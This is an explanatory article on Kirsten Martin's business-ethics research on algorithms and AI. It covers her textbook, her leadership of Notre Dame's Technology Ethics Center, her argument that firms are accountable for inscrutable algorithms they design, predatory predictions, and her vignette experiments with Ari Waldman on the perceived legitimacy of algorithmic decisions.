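# Kirsten Martin's research on the ethics of data, algorithms and AI at Notre Dame

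## Martin's career, textbook and role at the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center

Kirsten Martin is a business ethicist who studies what companies owe the people affected by their data and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since July 1, 2025, she has been dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Before that, she held a chair in technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame. From 2021 to 2023, she also directed the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND TEC), which connects faculty across the university who work on technology ethics.

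Martin earned a bachelor's degree in industrial and operations engineering at the University of Michigan, then an MBA and a doctorate at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. In April 2020, Dennis (2020) reported in *Kirsten Martin joins Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center* that Notre Dame had recruited her from George Washington University, where she taught business ethics and chaired a department. She started that fall, with tenure in the business school. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*, she was appointed to the deanship after an international search. In July 2025, the university also made her interim faculty director of its Block Center for Technology and Society.

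Martin published some of her central papers before she joined Notre Dame. Her social contract account of online privacy appeared in 2016 and her main article on accountability for algorithms in 2019, according to the publication list of the Mendoza School of Business, where she held her Notre Dame professorship. Her experiments with the legal scholar Ari Waldman on when people accept an algorithm's decision appeared in 2022.

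### Stakeholders, firms and value-laden technology

A stakeholder is anyone who affects a firm or is affected by its actions. The term is closely associated with R. Edward Freeman of the University of Virginia, with whom Martin has written a book. It widens the range of people to whom a company is accountable. For example, if a store's facial recognition system mistakes a shopper for a thief, the shopper is a stakeholder of the company that built the system, despite having no contract with it.

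Business ethicists also distinguish a firm's responsibility from that of its employees. An engineer may write the faulty line of code, but the firm chose the product's purpose, decided how much testing to pay for and took the revenue. Those decisions can cause harm that no single employee intended or had the power to stop. So the firm may owe something to the people it hurt even if no employee deserves much blame.

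Most of Martin's research rests on the idea that technology is value-laden, meaning that its design favors some outcomes, principles or people over others. In the opening chapter of her textbook, *Ethics of Data and Analytics*, she borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which was so large and expensive that it drove smaller farmers out of the market, although nobody had planned this.

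Martin sets this view against two older ones. Technological determinists treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic and shapes society. Social determinists hold that technology is neutral and that the results depend on the people who use it or the data they feed it. She hears the first view in sentences such as "The algorithm decided" and the second in "it's just the data". Both ways of talking leave out the developers, and she builds her case for holding them accountable on that omission.

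Scholars who agree that technology carries values disagree about how far this goes. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum define bias in a computer system as systematic and unfair discrimination, so a system could have none. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values are part of how algorithmic decisions work, so no program could be free of them. Martin leans toward Johnson's view. This broader claim is easier to defend but proves less, because if every design favors someone, calling a design value-laden does not condemn it. It also does not settle whether a biased program is worse than the biased person it replaces. Alex Miller has argued for using algorithms because they are less biased than people. Martin concedes that people are poor decision-makers, but she objects to moving from the claim that technology can be an improvement, if people design it properly, to the claim that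 it always is.

### Why business ethicists overlooked large technology firms

Martin thinks her own discipline was slow to apply these ideas where they mattered most. She tries to explain the delay in *Who Counts in Business Ethics* (Martin, 2023), the printed version of a presidential address to the Society for Business Ethics. She starts with Gamergate, a 2014 campaign in which thousands of people in the video-game community coordinated on social media to harass and threaten women in the industry. Hacked pictures of celebrities also went viral there that year. Legal scholars and computer scientists examined what platforms owe the victims, and forty-six US states passed laws against nonconsensual pornography between 2013 and 2019. Martin found that business ethics journals published nothing on platform harms in those years.

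Anyone used to thinking about buyers and sellers can easily miss this harm. On a social media platform, one user supplies content, another looks at it, and the platform earns advertising money from the attention. The woman in the stolen picture takes no part in this exchange. She may not have an account, and she cannot take her business elsewhere because she is not a customer. Martin calls people in this position marginalized stakeholders. The firm's decisions hurt them, but they have no power over the firm and no real relationship with it. They also tend to come from groups with little power in society, such as women in the case of faked and stolen sexual images, and racial and ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ people in the case of targeted harassment.

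To explain why her colleagues did not see them, Martin turns to standpoint theory, a body of critical thought about how power shapes knowledge. On this view, what scholars recognize as a problem depends partly on what they have lived through, so a discipline with a narrow membership will overlook harms that its members do not suffer. She then counted the authors of every article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, the society's journal, since its first issue in 1991. Men made up 78 percent of them. Men writing alone produced 51 percent of the articles and all-male teams another 22 percent, against 12 percent for women alone or in all-female teams. (The introduction to the address gives "over 70 percent" all-male as the current state of the journal. In the analysis it is the total for three decades, during which the share of men fell.)

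Special issues, which have guest editors with expertise in the topic, had more female authors and more mixed-gender teams than regular issues, though two special issues in 2012 had no female authors. Martin infers that a more varied pool of authors existed but either did not submit to the regular issues or was not accepted. She offered the data to the journal's editors, who told her they were not interested.

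The count shows that the discipline was narrow, but not that narrowness caused the neglect, because Martin did not compare what men and women wrote about. Her figures on philosophy also weaken the link. She lists it among the disciplines that built up research on technology ethics early, yet she cites a finding that women were only 13 percent of authors in elite philosophy publications, against 22 percent in *Business Ethics Quarterly*. Philosophers' work on technology may have come from the margins of their field, which would fit standpoint theory well. But the makeup of a discipline cannot fully explain the neglect, and more ordinary causes, such as which companies business scholars were used to studying, remain possible.

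Martin argues that business ethicists should join the debate now because they can ask what a company is for and whether a given tool serves that purpose. In her view, scholars in law and computer science tend to assume that business is simply bad because they know little about how firms work, while management scholars too often take claims of efficiency and accuracy on trust. One of her examples is an argument by Vikram Bhargava and Pooria Assadi that firms lose something when they hand job interviews to an algorithm, even if it chooses perfectly.

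### The textbook

Three months before the address, Martin had published a textbook meant to bring these questions into business schools. *Ethics of Data and Analytics* (Martin, 2022) collects 55 readings in eleven chapters, eight of them her own. Most chapters open with journalism about a real system, followed by scholarship that students can use to analyze the case.

| Chapter | One of its cases | What students read with it |
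|---|---|---|
| 1. Value-laden biases | Stanford's vaccine algorithm | Politics of artifacts; bias in computer systems |
| 2. Ethical theories | A face-search website open to anyone | Virtue ethics; ethics of care; critical race theory |
| 3. Privacy and shared responsibility | Ad targeting by location | Contextual and social contract accounts of privacy |
| 4. Surveillance and power | Location records from twelve million phones | The electronic panopticon; visibility and exposure |
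| 5. Purpose of the corporation | Face scanning of job applicants | Stakeholder theory; corporate purpose |
| 6. Fairness and justice | Criminal risk scores | Rival theories of justice |
| 7. Discrimination | Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool | Disparate impact; limits of antidiscrimination thinking |
| 8. Creating outcomes and accuracy | A sheriff's labeling of schoolchildren as potential criminals | Overreliance on metrics; design of ethical algorithms |
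| 9. Gamification and manipulation | Uber's psychological tricks on drivers | Gamification; manipulation; social media addiction |
| 10. Transparency and accountability | Houston teachers' fight over a secret evaluation system | Contestability of automated decisions |
| 11. AI, research and corporations | Responsibility for AI ethics at Google | Value judgments in science |

In its summary of *Ethics of Data and Analytics*, the publisher identifies three themes. The first is that programs are value-laden, which makes the developer's role important. The second is that design is critical, and most of the cases aim to improve it. The third is power, including who has it, who keeps it and whom it leaves out. The publisher also says the book presents several ethical approaches without prioritizing any, but then describes a focus on critical theories for questioning existing power structures. The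 contents lean toward those critical theories. The book includes Robert Nozick's libertarian account of justice, but Miller's defense of algorithms appears only in Martin's introduction to the first chapter, where she criticizes it.

The first reading in the book is an example of this pairing. In December 2020, Eileen Guo and Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* on how Stanford's medical center allotted its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians, although many residents worked on the front line. It also included some administrators and doctors who saw patients remotely. The algorithm was a simple formula that gave staff points for age, for infection rates in their job and department, and under state health guidelines. It did not measure contact with infected patients. Residents rotate between departments, so they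 missed the points that came with a fixed post, and most were too young to earn many points for age.

In her introduction, Martin explains how to apply each theoretical reading, using a program that tracks therapy patients' facial expressions and an insurance company's claims bot. The same steps apply to Stanford's formula. A student following Winner would first ask what arrangement of power the formula created, and then whether any such formula must create it or whether particular design choices did. At Stanford the design choices did, because adding a term for patient contact would have changed the order of the line. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have the student ask where the bias entered, so that the hospital knows what to repair. The bias could have already been in the personnel records, come from the technical rule that tied points to a department, or emerged only when Stanford ran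 the formula on a staff with many people who rotate.

Johnson's reading explains why better data would not be enough. Even with perfect records, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the risk of dying from the virus, which rises with age, against the risk of catching it at work. When officials blame "the algorithm", as Stanford's did, a student who has read Martin will notice that they are blaming a formula for decisions made by the people who wrote it.

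The Stanford case is easy in one respect, because the hospital soon agreed that the result was wrong. The first chapter's tools are good for finding where values entered a system, but they are less useful for ranking a 64-year-old administrator against a 30-year-old resident. For that, students need the theories of justice, which don't come until chapter 6 and conflict with one another.

There is little evidence of how teachers and reviewers received the book. The University of Notre Dame said in its announcement that the book includes suggestions for using the cases in class. It also quoted Martin on how engaged her students are, but that is the author's own account. Notre Dame also offers an online course. According to Class Central's listing, *Ethics of Technology*, the course covers subjects ranging from privacy and surveillance to stakeholder theory and the use of machine learning to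 predict crime. These subjects are close to the book's table of contents, but the course description mentions neither the book nor Martin.

### Influence on ND TEC

Martin's research shaped part of ND TEC's public programming, but there is little evidence that it shaped the rest of the center's agenda. Notre Dame established the center in September 2019, a year before Martin arrived, under the law professor Mark McKenna. In June 2020, its mission was to support research on technology's impact on humanity, help develop courses, and work with industry, nonprofits and government on technology policy (NDWorks, *Law professor Mark McKenna named founding director*). Only the wording of the mission had changed when Fox (2021), in *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame’s Technology Ethics Center*, announced Martin's appointment as director from July 1, 2021. The center's largest partnership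 was also in place by then. Its applied research arm, the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, launched in June 2020, according to headlines from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center.

Martin's research may well have influenced the center, rather than the reverse. McKenna recruited her as an "anchor member" because of work she had already published, so one would expect her subjects to match the center's even if she had not changed her research.

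Her influence is clearest in TEC Talks. The series began in spring 2021, before she became director, as live online events about misinformation, according to ThinkND's *TEC Talks Podcast* (2022). Her first series as director, that fall, was on "Technology and Power", which is also a theme of her textbook. In 2022 the center turned the talks into a podcast with Martin as host. The episodes listed in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *TEC Talks* stay close to her research, covering privacy harms, algorithmic fairness and the governance of data. Guests have included Waldman, her co-author, and Amandalynne Paullada, whose article on machine translation Martin cites in the presidential address.

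The undergraduate minor in technology ethics is harder to credit to any one person. It opened in August 2022, while Martin was director, and in her letter about the center, *Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center*, she said she expected the minor to become a signature program. Its topics include bias in computer decisions and institutions' duty to protect people's data, both subjects of her own work. But course development had been part of the center's mission from the start, and Warren von Eschenbach, its associate director for academic affairs, explained the minor's purpose in The Observer's *University rolls out new tech ethics minor* (2022).

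The center also sponsored postdoctoral fellows jointly with the IBM lab, and it funded one of Martin and Waldman's studies of algorithmic decisions. That grant shows that the center supported her research, but it is little evidence of whether her research influenced the center.

Martin's term ended in 2023. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who was already leading a university-wide ethics initiative, became acting director (Garry, *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership*). In July 2024 Notre Dame launched an Institute for Ethics and the Common Good under Sullivan and moved the IBM lab into it. It is unclear whether ND TEC still has a director or much separate existence. The university's overview of the field, *Technology Ethics*, points readers to the IBM lab and two other units but not to ND TEC. Sullivan still led the institute in August 2026 (Odell, 2026),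 and Megan McDermott runs Notre Dame's side of the lab.

The priorities have also changed. The institute's largest AI project is DELTA, a Christian-inspired ethical framework for which it received $50.8 million from the Lilly Endowment in December 2025, according to the Notre Dame Ethics Initiative's *2025 Year-End Update* (2025). The lab has organized its agenda around the future of work as AI systems begin to act on their own, according to the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026). Some of its projects are close to Martin's interests. One graduate fellow is using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from Nissenbaum, another of Martin's co-authors, to study how AI agents should share information with each other. The lab's description of the project does not credit Martin, and the theory is so widely known that the student may have learned of it elsewhere.

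## Why firms answer for the mistakes of algorithms they design

Martin's main argument about algorithms is that a firm can become responsible for a decision by designing a tool that nobody else can check. She made it in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, which she posted as a draft in 2017 and which appeared in print in 2019. In June 2019 she turned it into advice for managers in an article for *MIS Quarterly Executive*. Both papers predate her move to Notre Dame.

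### The argument from design

Martin borrows her starting point from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote about automatic door-closers. A porter who shuts a door also takes care that it doesn't hit anyone. Once a machine replaces the porter, that duty falls to whoever designs the machine. Martin thinks the same happens when an algorithm takes over part of a decision. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

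1. Whoever designs an algorithm settles which tasks in a decision the algorithm will perform and which it will leave to people.
2. If the design shuts people out of a task, such as checking an answer for mistakes, they cannot take responsibility for that task.
3. The task still needs doing, and the firm chose the design and sold it for use in that decision.
4. So the firm is accountable for the ethical implications of the algorithm in use.

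Martin argues that a developer is more accountable for a program too complex for anyone to follow, because the complexity stops everyone else from catching the mistakes. Developers commonly use complexity as an excuse, but accepting it would give firms a reason to build complicated systems.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If users cannot take responsibility, it follows only that users are not responsible, and perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Deborah Johnson has discussed this possibility as a "responsibility gap". According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Johnson argued that such gaps come from people's deliberate decisions and never from the technology alone.

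Martin gives three reasons for holding developers responsible. First, if they don't build in a way to catch mistakes, no one else can add it later, so they have a duty like a doctor's duty to give aid. Second, a firm that sells software to courts enters a social contract with a community where due process is the norm, and if it won't explain its product, it should not sell it there. Third, the philosopher Richard Rudner held that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Martin says the same of computer scientists, so planning for mistakes is part of doing their job well.

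Of these, the social contract gives the best support for blaming the firm rather than its engineers, because the firm chose to enter the market. This argument is weaker when a buyer uses a tool for a purpose the seller never offered it for. Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019), in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, add two reasons that apply to firms directly: corporations control most design choices, and no outside agency yet existed to examine new digital technologies. They accept that the second may change.

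### Catching mistakes

In an article for managers, Martin starts by assuming that every way of making decisions produces mistakes. A category mistake puts a person into the wrong group. It can be a false positive, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime when they won't, or a false negative, such as rejecting a good job candidate. A process mistake lies in how someone reached the decision and can occur even when the outcome is right, as when an employer considers candidates' marital status but still promotes the best one.

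Someone then has to identify, judge and correct the mistakes. Some can be hard to identify. An employer, for example, seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

How serious an algorithm's mistake is depends on the setting. Doctors would rather investigate a healthy patient than miss a cancer, while criminal courts would rather free a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one. Even within one hiring process, a firm may want to be generous when choosing whom to interview and strict when making an offer. Correcting mistakes matters most when a program learns from its own past results, because an uncorrected mistake becomes part of the data used for later decisions.

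Martin argues that a firm has no moral excuse for failing to govern its algorithms' mistakes, even though a mistake itself may be excusable. A firm may not foresee that its software will confuse two particular people, but it knows the software will sometimes be wrong and decides whether to provide for those errors.

In *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023), Villegas-Galaviz and Martin suggested why firms neglect this duty. People tend to behave less ethically toward those they do not see, and AI puts distance between the people who make a decision and those it affects. This distance can be physical or cultural, or come from hierarchy and complicated procedures. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend the ethics of care, which focuses on a person's circumstances, vulnerability and dependence on others. One of their examples is Facebook's software, which labeled Black people as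 "primates" in 2021. They note that companies apologized for such mistakes but the mistakes persisted. By Martin's 2019 standard, an apology might be enough for the first mistake but would not excuse a firm for leaving the cause in place.

She proposes two design features that let users govern mistakes. The first, social embeddedness, means setting an answer beside similar cases. A sentencing tool could show a judge how a defendant's score compares with the scores of others convicted of the same crime, or how it would change if one of the inputs were different. The second, reflection, is the power to go back, challenge an answer and change how the system works in future. The two features give four combinations:

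| Social embeddedness | Reflection | What users can do | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Identify, judge and correct mistakes | Mostly the user |
| High | Low | Identify and judge mistakes, but not correct them | Martin does not say |
| Low | High | Correct mistakes, but not easily find them | Martin does not say |
| Low | Low | None of these | Mostly the developer |

Martin says only that users will find the two mixed designs "not useful", but her argument also implies that if responsibility follows the tasks a design takes away, the developer should answer for whichever task is missing.

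### COMPAS, Catherine Taylor and the threshold

Some US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica found in 2016 that it mislabeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white defendants. These errors are category mistakes. Martin also treats a father's criminal history as an improper factor, so using it would be a process mistake. Defendants could not challenge the factors behind their scores because the details were secret. COMPAS therefore offered little embeddedness or reflection, and Martin concludes that it had too large a role in decisions about people's liberty.

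Even a fully open tool would leave a difficult choice between kinds of unfairness. In *Note de lecture, UE 902 EC 5*, a student's commentary on Martin's argument, Vacher (2022) points to a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. If two groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and produce equal error rates in each. Vacher infers that firms alone cannot always be responsible for the unfairness. But the proof does not settle which kind of unfairness a court should accept, and if the vendor makes that choice in secret, Martin's argument still applies to the vendor.

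In a much simpler failure, a background check attributed damaging facts about someone else to Catherine Taylor, and the Red Cross refused her a job. The same false match counted against her when she applied for federal housing, but this time an official questioned whether the file was about her. Martin uses the case to show how a person can reduce an algorithm's role by refusing to treat its result as final.

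The comparison also creates a problem for Martin's argument. The faulty match was the same both times, but the people who received it behaved differently. So design does not fully determine an algorithm's role, and the Red Cross may deserve some of the blame for not checking.

Martin generalizes from such cases with a threshold model. She plots the size of the algorithm's role against the importance of the decision, which ranges from minimal to pivotal. Pivotal decisions, such as sentencing or hiring, matter greatly in a person's life or in society. The more important the decision, the smaller the algorithm's role should be.

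A system can cross the threshold when its role in a decision grows or when the decision becomes more important. COMPAS crossed it in the first way, when courts gave the program a larger part in a decision that was already pivotal. Facebook's news feed crossed it in the second way, as more people came to rely on the site for news. After complaints of political bias, Facebook then removed the employees who checked its trending stories and gave the algorithm a larger role, although under Martin's model that role should have shrunk.

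The model does not specify where the line falls. Neither axis has units, and Martin says more work is needed on how to divide tasks between algorithms and people. Her examples of prison sentences and cereal advertisements are clear extremes, but many cases lie between them. Rejection by one employer's screening program may matter little to someone with fifty other applications, but a great deal if the other employers use the same program.

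The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* sorts algorithms by complexity and importance, and suggests that a simple algorithm in an important decision may need only some explanation. Martin's classification leaves out technical complexity, so it deals better with Stanford's vaccine formula, which was simple but had a large role in deciding who was vaccinated first.

A more serious gap is that neither graph has an axis for accuracy. Suppose a diagnostic program makes fewer mistakes alone than when doctors can overrule it. Martin's model would still give the doctors the larger role, which would expose patients to more mistakes. She tells managers to ask whether the algorithm outperforms people, but she doesn't explain how the answer should change the threshold. A defendant's right to challenge the evidence in court may justify some loss of accuracy, but such a loss is harder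 to justify in a cancer diagnosis.

### Predatory predictions

These methods for catching mistakes depend on the mistakes eventually becoming apparent. In *Predatory predictions and the ethics of predictive analytics*, Martin (2023) describes predictions whose mistakes may stay hidden, because the penalty attached to a label helps bring about the predicted outcome and so makes the label look correct. She calls such predictions predatory.

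In a hypothetical case, a lender's program marks 200 borrowers as high-risk, and the lender charges them a higher interest rate. At the ordinary rate, 40 would have defaulted. The higher payments cause 60 more to default. With 100 defaults among the 200 borrowers, the program's apparent precision, the share of its high-risk labels that prove correct, is 50 percent. At the ordinary rate, it would have been 20 percent. The 60 additional borrowers were false positives when the program marked them, but the lender's records now show them as correct predictions.

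Those 60 borrowers pay the most. Another 100 repay their loans in full but pay extra interest for a risk they did not pose. The lender collects that interest, and whoever sold the program can advertise its accuracy.

The lender does not always profit, however. If each additional default costs it $1,000, it must collect more than $600 extra from each of the 100 borrowers who repay to make a profit. This is easier when it can seize and resell a car or a house. The company that sells the program bears none of these losses, so it may have a stronger incentive than the lender to leave the figure unexamined.

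Martin concludes that firms have three duties. They should separate the program's predictive power from the effect of how they treat the people it marks, bear more of the burden of penalizing people, and justify both their predictions and their use of the program at all. In the example, the lender could meet the first duty by charging the ordinary rate to half of the marked borrowers, chosen at random. About 20 of those 100 would default, compared with 50 of the 100 who paid the higher rate, and the difference would be the effect of that rate.

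Lower penalties can also do harm. Kroll (2018) warns in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that raising the credit scores of an underrated minority group could lead to more defaults if the new loans went to unqualified members. In both cases, a lender has to study how its scores affect borrowers as well as how well they predict.

### Human checks in name only

Martin argues that a firm cannot escape blame just by having a person approve the result. Judges who saw COMPAS scores were free to disregard them, but a judge who sees only a score has no way of knowing when to do so. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about public officials, arguing that even experts cannot catch a failing model if they cannot see how it works, and so rely on it too much.

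A check that looks adequate on paper is a harder case. Under Martin's scheme, the burden moves to users once a tool offers both embeddedness and reflection. A firm could add a comparison screen and an override button, then blame the overworked employee who never used them. M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Martin cites crumple zones in aviation as a precedent for giving people responsibility in important decisions. But Elish's subtitle calls these stories "cautionary tales", and the warning applies to Martin's proposal.

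There is some evidence that the features she recommends can fail in use. In a study of eight sitting US state judges, researchers added "what if" explanations to a pretrial risk tool, showing how its output would change if facts about the defendant were different. This is close to one of Martin's suggestions for embeddedness. The judges first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations, saying that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The study is too small and narrow to show that such features generally fail, but developers should not assume that they work. Developers could test them by inserting known mistakes into the tool's output and counting how many users catch.

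Martin's scheme also takes too much responsibility away from the user of an inscrutable algorithm when it describes that user as "relieved of burden", since a court that buys a secret tool has made a choice too. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) holds that human decision-makers must ultimately take responsibility, whatever help they receive from an algorithm. A data supplier, a software vendor and a consultant may also be involved. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", as *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recounts.

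None of this defeats Martin's argument, because holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. The vendor can be responsible for hiding the mistakes, and the court for buying a tool it could not check.

Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2019), in *Managing Algorithmic Accountability*, agree with Martin that complexity is no excuse, but object that she does not show how accountability would work when systems are opaque and keep changing. They also deny that developers are necessarily better placed than others to judge an algorithm's flaws, since many flaws appear only in use and the people affected may notice them first. They want firms to discuss their systems continually with those people, under four principles: participation, comprehension, multivocality (room for many voices) and responsiveness.

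This criticism limits Martin's argument from unique position but does not refute it. Developers may be the only people able to build in an appeals process and still be poor judges of what counts as a mistake. As a stakeholder theorist, Martin has good reason to accept that affected people should help decide. But discussion cannot replace accountability, because a firm can invite criticism and then ignore it. Buhmann and colleagues recognize this danger and list manipulation among the strategies open to firms.

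### Whether inscrutability is a choice

Martin says that justified inscrutability is rare. Kroll, a computer scientist, defends this position more fully. In his view, people can understand a system without following every step of its calculations. They can examine what its designers wanted it to do and why they chose that design, and test its inputs, outputs and effects. Whoever deploys a system has already judged it fit for some purpose, so they should be able to give their reasons. If they have none, Kroll calls the result "malpractice".

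Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of machine learning are generally hard to understand. But he doubts that explaining each decision to the person affected would solve the problem, because individual explanations can miss discrimination that shows up only across a group. He would rather require firms to test their systems and publish their assumptions. His example is a lending model that learns to score borrowers by their clothes. Clothes may correlate with income, but wearing good ones does not make a borrower creditworthy, so a proper review would reject the model.

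*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argued that unpredictable outcomes are inherent in the systems that manage workers on platforms such as Uber and Lyft. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) had already answered similar worries, in part by noting that many decision systems use simpler models that people can interpret. Taylor's background check shows that a serious mistake may come from something as simple as a wrong match.

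Martin's argument holds even if Kroll is wrong about some systems. Even if no one could ever explain how a program reaches its answers, the firm would still have chosen to sell it for sentencing, where defendants have a right to challenge the case against them. Inherent opacity may excuse the firm for failing to explain a particular answer, but not for selling the program for a decision that requires explanations.

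### Generative AI and agents

Generative AI makes it harder to say who the designer is. A company that sells a general-purpose language model has not entered any particular decision context the way a maker of sentencing software has. Martin's social contract argument applies more directly to a firm that builds a hiring tool on top of the model and sells it to employers. But only the model's developer can change some of the model's features, so the argument from unique position still applies to the developer.

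Sometimes the user becomes a designer. *The VIBE-HI framework*, published in July 2026, examines software that clinicians create by "vibe coding", or describing what they want and letting a language model write the code. Programmers have always relied on some components they didn't understand, but they could usually read the part they wrote themselves. With vibe coding, the core of the program is opaque too. The framework attributes this opacity to how people work with the model, not to the model itself, which fits Martin's view that inscrutability is usually chosen. By her reasoning, a clinician who gives colleagues a tool without understanding its code takes on a developer's responsibility for it.

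AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, which can also leave people too little time to check each step. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines opacity as a responsible person's inability to follow the steps from input to output in a timely manner. It leaves open whether this inability comes from physical reality or from a judgment that checking costs too much. A manager who approves an agent's work after thousands of steps may be able to cancel the result but not to find the mistake in it. In Martin's terms, such a system has high reflection and low embeddedness, one of the two combinations for which she assigns no responsibility.

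Some philosophers ask whether the agent itself could be held to account. Vierkant (2026), in *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, distinguishes two purposes this might serve, producing better consequences and helping the agent develop. Martin holds the firm accountable, which can serve either purpose, since a firm can compensate the people it harmed and change how it designs its next product.

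## When people accept a decision made by an algorithm

Martin's work on accountability sets out what firms owe the people their algorithms affect. Martin and Waldman studied a separate question, whether those people will accept the results, in two sets of experiments. Both measure perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people judge a decision proper. People may accept an unfair decision or reject a fair one, so perceived legitimacy is different from moral justification.

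The experiments build on research into courts and policing. Tom Tyler found that people were still willing to comply with an official decision that went against them if the process was fair. Many legal scholars hope the same will hold for algorithms and have proposed notices, audits, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested whether such procedures make people more willing to accept decisions by companies.

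### The factorial vignette survey

If a researcher asks people directly whether race should affect hiring, some will give the answer that makes them look good. A factorial vignette survey is meant to avoid this problem. Each person rates many short scenarios, called vignettes, whose details vary at random. Because the details vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the average rating.

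Martin and Waldman's template has up to four parts: a decision, its outcome, a further factor the program used, and a form of oversight. One vignette built from it might read:

> A grocery store uses a computer program to choose whom to hire, based on each applicant's predicted success in the job. The store rejects an applicant. The program turns out to have also relied on the day of the week. The store tells the applicant that a review board hears appeals.

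The next vignette might have the store hire the applicant, replace the day of the week with race, or mention an annual audit instead of an appeal. The template's five decisions, two outcomes, three factors and five forms of oversight give 150 possible versions. After each vignette, respondents moved a slider to show how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The slider ran from −100 to +100 but displayed no numbers.

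The five decisions were which advertisements a person sees, which songs a playlist suggests, whether a platform removes a video, whom a company hires and which claims an insurer pays. In a separate test, people rated the advertising and song decisions least important and the hiring and insurance decisions most important.

Martin and Waldman feared that mentioning race would obscure the effect of everything else, so they ran nine surveys with different combinations of details. Survey 2 described only the decision. Survey 3 added the outcome, Survey 4 the further factor and Survey 5 the oversight, and later surveys combined them. Survey 1 described decisions made by people instead of a program. Each survey had between 384 and 538 US respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Together, the respondents gave more than 113,000 ratings.

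### What changed the ratings of companies' decisions

Respondents judged algorithms less legitimate for important decisions than for unimportant ones, by 47 points in Survey 2. This fits Martin's threshold model. But the insurance vignettes may exaggerate the effect, because the program in them predicts how likely a policyholder is to fight the insurer. Respondents may have objected to that method rather than to using a program for an important decision.

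Appeals made bad outcomes much more acceptable, but the use of race made even good outcomes unacceptable:

| Vignette | Average rating, no oversight mentioned | Average rating with an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| Bad outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 |
| Good outcome, race used | −34.18 | −24.59 |
| Bad outcome, race used | −43.59 | −33.17 |

The 22-point rise for bad outcomes overstates how much an appeal adds to a simple notice. It comes from comparing two surveys with different respondents, and those in the first survey read nothing about oversight. Survey 9 described outcomes and oversight but no improper factor. Its respondents rated decisions with an appeal 8.33 points higher than decisions with only a notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes.

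In Survey 4, using the day of the week as a factor lowered a decision's score by 35 points, and using race lowered it by 47. The day of the week doesn't single out any group, so respondents seem to have objected to irrelevant reasons as well as discriminatory ones. Relying on either kind of reason is a process mistake in Martin's terms, and respondents gave lower scores for it even when the person got the job or the payment.

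Ratings differed little when people, rather than a program, made the decision. The average rating was −17.11 in Survey 1, where people decided, and −20.65 in Survey 7, which gave the same kinds of details about a program. Using race lowered ratings by about 40 points when people decided and 42 when the program did.

### Oversight that did not help

Martin and Waldman expected stronger oversight to bring higher ratings. In Survey 5, an appeal did rate above a notice that a computer had made the decision, but audits, human oversight and impact assessments all rated below it. Martin and Waldman give this pattern in their summary of findings. It weakened or changed in the other three surveys that included oversight:

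| Points above or below mere notice | Survey 5: oversight only | Survey 6: with improper factors | Survey 8: with outcomes and improper factors | Survey 9: with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +4.54* | +1.10 | +1.65 | +8.33* |
| Audit | −3.01* | +1.40 | +2.15 | +2.96* |
| Human oversight | −6.49* | −2.78 | +0.28 | −0.44 |
| Impact assessment | −6.58* | −1.83 | −2.02 | −4.61* |

An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the feature had no effect. None of the differences in Surveys 6 and 8 has an asterisk. In Survey 9, audits rated higher than notice, and human oversight rated about the same. Only impact assessments rated slightly below notice in all four surveys. So the surveys give good evidence that appeals help when no improper factor is involved, and some evidence that impact assessments do not. They do not show that audits or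 human oversight generally make decisions less acceptable.

One possible explanation is that an audit or an overseer makes people suspect a problem where none has appeared. Respondents in Survey 5 did not know how the decision turned out, so they knew of no harm that an overseer could have prevented. In Survey 9, where half the outcomes were bad, the penalty for human oversight disappeared. The surveys did not test this explanation directly.

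### Do good outcomes matter for unimportant decisions?

In their discussion, Martin and Waldman say that good outcomes raised the legitimacy of important decisions but not of unimportant ones. Their averages from Survey 3 appear to contradict this. The gap in average legitimacy between good and bad outcomes was almost 60 points for unimportant decisions (50.21 versus −9.31) but only about 27 for important ones (23.19 versus −3.49).

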